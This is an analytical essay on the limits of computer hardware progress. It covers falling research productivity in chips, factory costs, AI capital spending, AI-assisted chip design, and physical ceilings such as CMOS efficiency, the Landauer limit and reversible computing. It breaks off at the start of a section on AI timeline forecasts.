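| Lamps (lumens per watt) | 0.1, whale-wax candle | 325 | 3,200 | 1.4 |
| Heat engines | 0.5%, Newcomen | 100% | 200 | 1.6 |
| Airliner speed (km/h) | 160, late 1920s | 1,060, speed of sound | 6.6 | 1.2 |

None of these technologies could have improved a millionfold by these measures, however long engineers kept trying. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between the nineteenth century and 2006. The comparison is not exact, because cost can fall much further than a physical measure such as efficiency can improve, as happened with solar modules, but this is not nearly enough to explain the difference.

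The likely reason is that a calculation needs so little matter and energy. A lamp has to produce enough light to fill a room, and an airliner has to carry its passengers' weight. But a bit holds the same information whether a gear wheel or a few thousand electrons represent it, so engineers could keep shrinking the parts without reducing what the user gets. The other four fast-improving technologies also store, carry or read information, and they benefited from working at ever smaller scales.

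However, a technology can have room to improve without improving much. Calculating machines had even more room to improve in 1850 than computers did in 1950, but their price-performance hardly rose for the next 90 years.

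## The money and research behind each doubling

Even when chips have room to improve, they improve only if somebody pays researchers to find each improvement and then builds factories that can use it. Harris expects people to keep doing this because intelligence is so valuable. But each doubling of the transistor count has taken more effort than the last.

### Eighteen times as much research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling transistor counts took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

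The figure is based on research spending, not a headcount. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain that they added up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. If that income were $100,000, a budget of $10 billion would count as 100,000 researchers. Dividing by income removes the effect of rising pay.

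Research productivity is the transistor count's yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers. The growth rate stayed at about 35 percent (a doubling every two years) while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. It fell 6.8 percent a year, halving every ten years.

The result depends on which budgets count as chip research. Semiconductors made up 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010, so much of Intel's later research may have had little to do with Moore's Law. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for this in different ways and found that productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and 26. Intel's budget alone gives a factor of 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

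Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so one more doubling would add 32 million times the original density, and it is not surprising that this takes more people. Bloom and colleagues largely agree, and suggest that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The choice of title doesn't affect a forecast, because keeping up the doublings takes more and more research either way.

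In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute Bloom and colleagues' broader conclusion about the economy. They tracked US firms' patents over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research had risen. Their finding matters less for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured the growth in transistors directly, without using patents to stand in for ideas.

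### If research stopped growing

Bloom and colleagues describe the falling productivity with a simple equation:

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while the transistor count grew by 35 percent a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives 0.2, a measure of how much harder each doubling makes the next. To arrive in the same time, each doubling then needs 2^0.2 times as much research as the one before, or about 15 percent more.

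If S stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises. A then follows the curve that Groth and colleagues fitted to slowing economies, with β as the damping coefficient, and each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. Starting from a two-year doubling time, A grows by a factor of (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 50)^5, or about 1,800, over 50 years.

If research grows at a steady rate n instead, the growth rate of A approaches n/β. For example, if the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population, at 1 percent a year, transistor counts eventually grow by 5 percent a year and double every 14 years.

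| Research effort | Gain in 25 years | Gain in 50 years | Gain in 100 years | Doubling time after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 years | 5,793 | 34 million | 1.1 quadrillion | 2 years |
| Grows 1% a year | 230 | 5,000 | 360,000 | 7 years |
| Stays constant | 150 | 1,800 | 31,000 | 9 years |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 100 | 720 | 4,500 | 12 years |

The first row is roughly what happened after 1971. Another 50 years of that trend would take 32 times as much research as today, and a century would take 1,024 times as much. The industry could draw people from other work for a while, but not forever. Only the last row has a finite limit, about 31,000-fold.

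On this model, constant research still yields an 1,800-fold gain in 50 years, or more than ten doublings. Different ways of counting budgets put the gain between about 1,300-fold and 7,000-fold. The starting rate of progress matters much more. Transistor density no longer doubles every two years, and if it starts from the seven-year doubling time that imec's roadmap implies, constant research yields only a 31-fold gain in 50 years.

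Chips have also been an unusually easy case. Of all the fields for which Bloom and colleagues estimated β, semiconductors had nearly the lowest. For the productivity of the whole US economy, β was 3.4, so with constant research each doubling would take more than ten times as long as the last. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because companies expanded their research so fast, which they did because demand for better chips kept growing.

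### Factories and the companies that can afford them

A new process also needs a factory. The cost of a leading factory has risen from around $1 billion in the early 1990s to around $20 billion now. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost doubles every four years, but these figures imply a doubling about every seven. The newest machines for printing chips cost more than €300 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

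Worldwide chip sales also grew, from about $60 billion in 1992 to about $630 billion in 2024. The cost of a leading factory therefore rose from about a sixtieth of the industry's yearly sales to about a thirtieth. Relative to sales, it roughly doubled, which is much less than its 20-fold increase in dollars.

About two dozen companies could make the most advanced processors in the early 2000s, but most could not keep up. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel are still trying to lead, although Japan is funding a newcomer, Rapidus, and Chinese companies are trying to catch up without ASML's best machines. Memory production has also consolidated, with three companies making most of the world's DRAM.

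High fixed costs make progress depend on sales. Suppose a $20 billion factory makes 30,000 wafers a month and has to earn back its cost in five years. Each of the 1.8 million wafers it makes in that time has to bring in about $11,000 to cover the factory alone, on top of materials, staff and research. If the factory runs at half capacity, each wafer has to bring in about $22,000. A company that doubts it can sell enough chips will delay building the next factory, even if its researchers have the next process ready.

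### Growth from buying more chips

Total computing power can grow faster than any of this suggests, because companies can simply buy more chips. The computing power they add in a year is

new computing power = spending on chips × price-performance

and the installed total is the sum of what they added over the years, minus the chips they have retired.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of AI chip spending make it possible to separate the two factors. The table uses constant dollars and the bit-weighted measure of performance.

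| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.1-fold | Almost unchanged | 4-fold |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2025 | 3.9-fold | 2.6-fold | 10-fold |
| Whole period | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 40-fold |

Quarterly sales of computing power doubled 5.3 times in under three years, and four of those doublings came from higher spending. Spending accounted for practically all of the doublings in 2023. Over the next two years, better chips accounted for about two-fifths of the doublings.

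Growth in computing capacity has slowed since the rush of 2023, and the capacity companies add each quarter now doubles about every nine months. In October 2026 Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips. A November estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. These figures count chips when companies sell them, which can be some time before anyone switches them on.

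If spending levelled off, the capacity that companies add each year would grow only as fast as price-performance. Even if price-performance kept improving at its recent rate, annual additions would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months.

### How long spending can keep growing

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level, or growth of about 70 percent a year. The total includes buildings, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses as well as AI chips.

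Spending like this cannot keep doubling for long. If the four companies' spending doubled every year from $720 billion, it would reach $184 trillion after eight years. That would exceed world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year now, even if the world economy grew by 3 percent a year in the meantime. If spending grew by 70 percent a year instead, it would pass world output about two years later.

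The practical limit is much closer. The four companies' spending is about 0.6 percent of world output. If that share could rise to 5 percent, spending would grow about eightfold, or three more doublings. At 70 percent growth a year, that would take four years. Afterwards, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, and at 3 percent a year a doubling takes 23 years. Buying more chips could therefore add only a few doublings over half a century, which is too few to replace improvements in the chips themselves.

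The companies are nearing the limit of what they can pay for out of earnings. The Next Web (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that capital spending by the largest cloud companies was growing by about 70 percent a year, while cash from their operations was growing by 23 percent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts capital spending for 2026 at up to $828 billion for the four companies and SpaceX combined. Of those five, only Microsoft generated more cash from its operations in the third quarter than it spent on capital projects.

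They can still borrow or sell shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4 percent of US output in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. According to an August analysis listed there, which used Anthropic as its example, financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power for the leading AI companies. That may be right for the next year or two, but it does not show that companies could pay for continued doubling over the next ten.

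### What a war, a ban or a crash would cost

Harris thinks only something like a nuclear war would stop progress permanently. Lesser shocks could still interrupt it, and the growth formula shows how large the effect would be.

A war over Taiwan could plausibly disrupt progress in chips, because China claims the island and Taiwanese factories made about nine-tenths of the most advanced processors at the start of the decade. If price-performance would otherwise double every two years, a ten-year halt in all chip improvement would remove five doublings and cut the 50-year gain from 34 million-fold to about 1 million-fold. A permanent slowdown from two-year to three-year doublings would reduce that gain much more, to about 104,000-fold. If the doubling time were instead seven years, the ten-year halt would cut the gain from 141-fold to 52-fold.

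A halt would probably last less than ten years. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and had it in production by the end of 2024, though it relied on engineers and suppliers in Taiwan and used a process that was no longer the newest. After a war, companies would have to build factories without Taiwan's help. The immediate loss of new chips would be severe, but engineers in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Europe would still know how to make them.

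Regulation has so far changed who gets computing power more than how fast it improves. To stay within US export limits, Nvidia sold Chinese customers a less powerful chip, the H20. In Epoch AI's price data for 2024, the H20 gave about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. Epoch AI also estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Outside China, performance per dollar kept rising. A worldwide limit on chips, however, could hold progress back for as long as governments enforced it.

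A collapse in demand is the easiest of the three to imagine. On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried about AI spending and partly because Intel issued a poor forecast. After the dot-com boom, worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001 and did not pass their 2000 level until 2004. Even so, the price-performance of CPUs doubled every year and a half between 2000 and 2005, according to Coyle and Hampton's figures.

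That is reassuring about price-performance, but a crash today could do more damage than the one in 2001. Back then, shrinking transistors still brought large gains, and many more companies were competing to make them. Now three companies are left and each factory costs $20 billion, so one cancelled project can delay a whole generation. Growth in total computing power would slow the most, because so much of it has recently come from spending.

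### Whether AI can do the research

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper on research productivity, warns elsewhere that US growth could slow markedly because it has relied on a rising share of people doing research. But he also thinks that, in the longer term, AI could assist researchers or even replace them.

AI would raise research effort, S in the equation. If that effort is otherwise constant, multiplying it by m brings m years of progress in each year. If AI permanently doubled the effective number of chip researchers, 50 years would bring the progress that otherwise takes 100, a gain of 31,000-fold instead of 1,800-fold. If AI multiplied the number by ten, the 50-year gain would be about 58 million-fold, more than steady two-year doublings would give.

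AI already does some chip design. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaChip, its system for arranging the blocks of a circuit, had shortened the wiring in part of a new TPU by 6.2 percent compared with the human designers' layout. In May 2025 it presented AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test many versions of a program. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve also sped up a key step in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut training time by 1 percent.

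These changes improved designs that experts had already worked on hard, but the gains are small. Doubling every two years requires growth of 41 percent a year, and none of these changes comes near that. Google DeepMind noted that its ordinary design software had independently caught the unnecessary bits at a later stage.

AI has become much more capable since then, and researchers use it far more. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. In August, 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial part of the research. Investors expect AI use to grow in chip design too. Ricursive Intelligence, which two of AlphaChip's creators founded to automate chip design, raised $300 million in January 2026. But the funding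 reflects investors' hopes, and the usage figures come from software and mathematics, so neither shows how much faster chips will improve.

Something other than a shortage of ideas may also be limiting growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* says that adding many AI researchers is the right remedy if Bloom and colleagues have correctly identified the problem, but that the findings of Fort and colleagues cast doubt on their diagnosis. If firms already produce plenty of ideas but get less growth from them, adding researchers helps less.

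The factory is the likely bottleneck for chips. AI can simulate a transistor or check a circuit quickly, but engineers still have to make a new process work on real wafers, and a wafer takes about three months to pass through a leading factory. Amdahl's law applies here too. If half the time spent developing a new generation goes on experiments that AI cannot shorten, unlimited AI effort on the other half can only double the pace. The 50-year gain would then be at most 31,000-fold.

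## Physical limits and the room left below them

No amount of research by people or AI systems can improve computers beyond what physics allows. But physics leaves plenty of room for improvement, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026). The nearest limits apply only to today's kind of chip, so a different technology might get past them. The farthest limits apply to every possible computer, but nobody knows how to build one that approaches them.

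### How small a transistor can get

A transistor that is switched off has to stop electrons from crossing its channel. If the channel is only a few atoms long, electrons cross anyway by quantum tunnelling. Epoch AI's 2022 forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, surveys estimates of the smallest workable transistor, most of which lie between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats about every half a nanometre, so there is no room to go much lower.

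Epoch AI fitted a formula to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 that predicts a GPU's speed from only the size of its transistors and the number of its cores. It then extended both trends until they met a limit. In the median forecast, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030. Designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each one until about 2033, when speed levels off. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI expected the plateau to begin between 2027 and 2035, at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s.

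Chips have already entered that range. AMD's MI300X reached 163 trillion in 2023, and Nvidia's Rubin does about 130 trillion. Rubin is less than three doublings, a factor of eight, below the top of the range.

Epoch AI's forecast covers only a GPU's ordinary cores, but most AI arithmetic now runs on matrix units. The matrix units in Nvidia's Rubin do about 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, four times the top of the forecast range. Epoch AI assumed that designers would use their transistors for more and simpler cores, but Nvidia has used many of them for matrix units. The H100 has about 4.7 million transistors per core, roughly twice the lowest figure that Epoch AI found among GPUs used for AI.

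The dates are also doubtful because Epoch AI used the names of manufacturing processes as a stand-in for transistor size, which worked well only for older GPUs. The names can reach the limit long before the transistors do. For example, imec's roadmap includes a generation called A7, nominally 0.7 nanometres, in the first half of the 2030s, but its gates will still be about 42 nanometres apart.

Epoch AI also left out stacking. It cites an outside estimate that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending partly on whether stacking succeeds. That is 4.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take 30 to 46 years at the pace of imec's roadmap.

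### The energy use of conventional silicon

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits, the standard kind of silicon circuit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations such a chip could ever do with one joule of energy. They considered 4-bit numbers, because shorter numbers take less energy to process. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

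energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

| Symbol | Meaning | Range considered |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N | Transistors switched, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C | Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| L | Length of wire per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

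The lower figure for N comes from a bare circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch at a time. Real chips need many more transistors because they also have to fetch instructions, move data and handle other number formats. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800.

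At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which allows about 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times. The geometric mean of their results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction.

Rubin does about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second in training and uses roughly 2,000 watts, or about 1.75 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Its efficiency could therefore improve about 270-fold, or eight doublings, before reaching the central estimate. With the typical error, the possible improvement is between 54-fold and 1,350-fold.

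The headroom is smaller for longer numbers. Ho and colleagues assume that an operation on numbers four times as long takes 16 times as much energy, so their limit for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. In 2023 they calculated that this limit was 207 times the H100's efficiency. It is about 120 times the efficiency of the B200, which uses about 1,000 watts.

The supply voltage matters most because the wiring energy is proportional to its square. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut that energy 36-fold. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but leakage makes such a low voltage wasteful. Ho and colleagues cite one study that found that total energy was lowest at around 0.2 volts, and another that put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

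Shorter wires would also save energy, but Ho and colleagues assume that wires shrink with transistor spacing. Imec expects a gate pitch of 39 nanometres in 2038, which would keep wires near the long end of the range. If they stayed that long, the limit would be about two and a half times lower.

The estimate is also optimistic because the model leaves out memory access and counts only the wires around the arithmetic circuits. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules, over 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. This fits Dettmers's argument that moving data limits chips more than arithmetic does.

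The number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, a trend known as Koomey's law. At the slower rate, Rubin's eight doublings would take about 22 years.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release a certain amount of heat, whatever the computer is made of. This follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy cannot fall. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. If a system has W equally likely states, its entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

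A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. It then has only one possible state, and its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2 to make up for this. Heat Q released at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

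A transistor that used only kT ln 2 of energy would be useless. The atoms in a chip are always vibrating, and they sometimes supply enough energy to push a bit over the barrier between 0 and 1. The chance of this at any moment is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. If E is kT ln 2, the chance is one half, so the bit's value is random.

Suppose a chip has 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second, and its owner will accept one error a year. The transistors switch about 3 × 10²⁷ times a year in total, so the chance of an error per switch, e^(−E/kT), must be below 1 in 3 × 10²⁷. This requires an energy barrier E of at least 63 kT, or about 90 times the Landauer limit. Error correction could allow a somewhat lower barrier, but the extra circuits would also use energy. Ho and colleagues' range for the energy of one switch is about 10 to 350 times the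 Landauer limit.

According to Physics World, one switching event in a modern chip uses femtojoules of energy. One femtojoule is about 350,000 times the Landauer limit. An October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review also puts today's chips less than six orders of magnitude above the limit, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

The headroom can also be calculated for a whole operation. If a 4-bit operation erases about 30 bits, one for each transistor that switches in the simplest multiplier, it must release at least 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. Rubin uses about 660,000 times as much energy, which leaves room for 19 doublings of energy efficiency. If each transistor needs 90 times the Landauer limit to switch reliably, the headroom falls to about 7,300-fold, or 13 doublings.

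### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer destroys information, as most ordinary circuits do. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. If the output is 0, nobody can tell which of three pairs of inputs produced it.

A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original inputs.

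Keeping every input would soon fill the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat after all. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM found a way round this. The computer does the calculation, copies the answer to blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which clears the intermediate results by undoing each step instead of erasing them. This takes about twice as many steps and temporarily needs extra memory.

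On silicon chips, the main benefit of reversible computing is the chance to reuse electrical energy. When an ordinary gate switches, it sends its charge to ground and loses the stored energy as heat, in an amount hundreds of thousands of times the Landauer limit. Recovering the charge requires a path back to the power supply. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing reversible circuits, explains that this path exists only if the circuit also undoes the calculation.

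The charge also has to move slowly. If a circuit with resistance R and capacitance C charges gradually over a time t, the energy it loses is approximately

(RC/t) × CV²

An ordinary gate with capacitance C and supply voltage V loses half of CV² as heat each time it charges, however long that takes. Raising the voltage gradually over a time t of 10RC, where R is the circuit's resistance, loses a tenth of CV², a fifth as much. Doubling t halves the loss, but a slower circuit has more time to leak current, which limits the savings.

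Halving the speed of a reversible chip halves the energy of each operation and cuts the chip's power to a quarter. Hannah Earley of Vaire, a London company that develops reversible chips, cites this factor of four in an interview with FirstPrinciples. Twice as many chips at half the speed would do the same work for half the electricity. By the same reasoning, using a hundredth of the electricity would take a hundred times as many chips.

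Michael Frank built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire's recent test chip, Ice River, goes further by putting its energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself. It runs at 500 megahertz, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for its adding circuit and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. If these factors are the energy a conventional circuit uses divided by the energy Vaire's uses, the adder saves 29 percent, which agrees with the roughly 30 percent reported in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*.

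A 29 percent energy saving amounts to half a doubling of efficiency, which conventional chips have recently gained in about a year. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had deliberately kept the logic simple and put more work into the power supply. A second design is meant to compete on speed, power and area, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*. Nobody can tell whether the savings will outweigh the extra circuitry until Vaire has tested that design.

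Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories expect gains in energy efficiency to slow soon and argue in Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* that further gains will require reversible computing. In *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, the blogger splittinginfinity is doubtful about reversible computing. Reversible designs are more complicated and their errors are harder to correct, and the blogger thinks the benefits are much weaker on Earth than in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove.

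### Superconducting circuits and the cost of cooling

Superconductors carry current without resistance, so circuits made from them can avoid most of the energy losses in silicon. The circuits closest to the Landauer limit are superconducting, but they work only at a few degrees above absolute zero.

In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (2025), Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov sent bits around a ring of 256 superconducting switches. Moving a bit from one switch to the next took less energy than the Landauer limit, at frequencies up to about 1.4 gigahertz. This is possible because the limit applies to erasing a bit, and moving a bit does not erase it. In a second ring, which included devices meant for reversible logic, each move took about 16 times the limit. Circuits that calculate use more energy; a superconducting adder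 from 2019, cited in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026), used 24 kT per switch, about 35 times the limit at its own temperature.

In October 2026, Fridman, Keren and colleagues reported in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* a memory bit that can operate at about five times the Landauer limit. They used a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current, in a thin niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. The vortex can rest in either of two places a few nanometres apart, which stand for 0 and 1. They pushed it back and forth with an alternating current, tracked its position with a magnetic microscope, and calculated the energy used from the delay between the push and the movement.

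The figure of five comes from a simulation based on these measurements. The experiment moved the vortex back and forth continuously, whereas an erasure moves a bit one way, and only if it isn't already in the right place. In the simulation, a full cycle of the experiment took four times as much energy as an erasure. The frequency was also low, at 150 kilohertz. Fridman and colleagues estimate that the bit could work at 250 megahertz with an energy use of about ten times the limit.

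These figures leave out the refrigerator. The Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin is about 4 × 10⁻²³ joules, as Adrien (2026), in *Cette mémoire approche la dépense énergétique fondamentale de la physique*, notes. That is 71 times lower than at room temperature. But moving one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least

(300 − 4.2) / 4.2 = 70 joules of work

Adding the original joule gives 71, which exactly cancels the advantage. Even with a perfect refrigerator, therefore, cooling a computer cannot lower the Landauer limit once the refrigerator's energy use is counted.

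Real refrigerators are less efficient. The large helium plants at particle accelerators use about 250 joules for each joule they remove, and small laboratory coolers use thousands. With a large plant, erasing the vortex bit would take about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules in total, 17 times the room-temperature limit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, cites a claim that the bit is a million times more efficient than today's chips and points out that refrigeration shrinks this advantage considerably. At 250 joules per joule removed, the advantage would fall from a million times to 4,000. The wires and circuits needed to control and read the bit would reduce it further.

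Superconducting computers also lack dense memory, which *Word and bit line operation* (Golod, Morlet-Decarnin and Krasnov, 2023) describes as one of the main obstacles to building them. The paper's own memory cell covers one square micrometre, several hundred times the area of a modern DRAM cell. In November 2026 MIT announced another candidate, a device that combines superconducting and magnetic layers and keeps its data without power (Mullen, 2026, *A tiny superconducting sandwich could help computers use less energy*). None of these devices is close to replacing the memory in an ordinary computer.

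### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

The most distant limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system needs a minimum time to change from one state to a completely different one, and that time is shorter when the system has more energy. If it has energy E, it can make at most

4E / h changes per second

where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this rule to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the laptop could do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. MIT Technology Review puts this about 35 orders of magnitude beyond current technology, or 116 doublings.

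No one could use such a machine, because to reach that speed Lloyd's laptop has to turn all its mass into energy, which would make it a fireball at hundreds of millions of degrees. A computer made of solid matter would have much less energy to use. If each atom in a kilogram of silicon contributed one electronvolt, about the energy of a chemical bond, the same formula would give 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second, ten orders of magnitude fewer.

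Even that figure requires almost perfectly reversible computing. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off 6 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 350 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Lloyd's limit shows that quantum mechanics will not stop computers from getting faster any time soon, but heat, materials and cost limit speed much earlier, so it is no evidence that anyone can build a machine even a thousand times faster than today's.

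### The headroom in years

Every row of the table starts from Rubin except the last, which uses MIT Technology Review's estimate. The last three columns give the years until progress would reach each limit at a constant doubling time.

| Limit | Headroom | Doublings | 2-year doubling | 5-year doubling | 10-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed of ordinary GPU cores, top of Epoch AI's range | 8-fold | 3 | 6 years | 15 years | 29 years |
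| Energy efficiency of conventional silicon | 270-fold | 8 | 16 | 40 | 81 |
| Reliable switching at 90 times the Landauer limit | 7,300-fold | 13 | 26 | 64 | 128 |
| Landauer limit | 660,000-fold | 19 | 39 | 97 | 193 |
| Lloyd's limit on speed | 10³⁵-fold | 116 | 230 | 580 | 1,160 |

Slow progress makes a nearby limit less urgent. Conventional silicon would run out of energy headroom in the early 2040s with a two-year doubling time, but not until early in the next century with a ten-year doubling time.

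Large errors in the estimates change the dates little when doubling is fast. If Ho and colleagues' limit is five times too low, conventional silicon has 2.3 more doublings than the table shows. Those would take less than five years at a two-year doubling time, but 23 years at a ten-year doubling time.

Reversible computing has no row because a reversible operation has no known minimum energy. Its practical limit is the number of slow chips that people can afford.

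### Why using less energy need not make computing cheaper

At today's prices, most of the remaining room to improve energy efficiency would do little for price-performance, because the hardware costs so much more than the electricity. Ho and colleagues give the example of an H100 that cost $30,000 in 2023. Running it at 700 watts for five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $3,000. If it used no electricity, the total cost would fall by only 9 percent.

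Better energy efficiency can indirectly lower the price of hardware, because a chip that uses less energy per operation can do more operations per second before it overheats. But it needs more circuits or a higher clock speed to do them, and if transistors stop getting cheaper, the extra circuits will add to the chip's cost.

Reversible chips could make computing more expensive even if they use less electricity. Suppose a buyer replaces one H100 with two reversible chips that each cost as much as the H100 and run at half its speed, and that together use half its electricity. The hardware cost would rise from $30,000 to $60,000 and the electricity cost would fall from $3,000 to $1,500, so the same computing would cost nearly twice as much.

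Electricity becomes the main cost only if hardware gets far cheaper. If the H100 were free, its $3,000 of electricity would remain, so computing would be 11 times cheaper. If its efficiency also improved by the factor of 207 that Ho and colleagues estimated for the most efficient silicon, the electricity for the same work would cost about $15, making computing about 2,200 times cheaper than on an H100 at full price.

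That is 11 doublings, the most that the price-performance of conventional silicon could improve for 16-bit arithmetic at constant electricity prices. Progress would reach this limit in 22 years if price-performance doubled every two years, and in 56 years if it doubled every five. Cutting the price of electricity to a tenth would add 3.3 doublings. The practical limit is lower, because buyers will always have to pay for the chips as well as the electricity.

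However, part of the H100's price was Nvidia's profit. Ho and colleagues note that the electricity for such chips already costs nearly as much as making them. If competition brought prices down towards manufacturing cost, energy efficiency would matter much more to buyers.

Energy efficiency already matters where electricity is scarce. According to *Media Monitor*, the largest cloud companies are adding computing capacity faster than the grid can supply power. With a fixed power supply, a data centre could do about 270 times as much 4-bit arithmetic on chips at Ho and colleagues' limit as on Rubin chips, if its owner could afford the more efficient chips.

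## Long-range AI forecasts built on slower hardware progress

Forecasters often predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much computing it would need and projecting when people will be able to afford that much. Slower hardware progress makes the predicted date later, and how much later depends on the rest of the calculation.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated the brain as proof that some finite amount of computing is enough. Her anchors range from the computing a brain does in one lifetime to all the computing animal brains did during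 evolution. The resulting estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

The other half of the model is what a buyer can afford:

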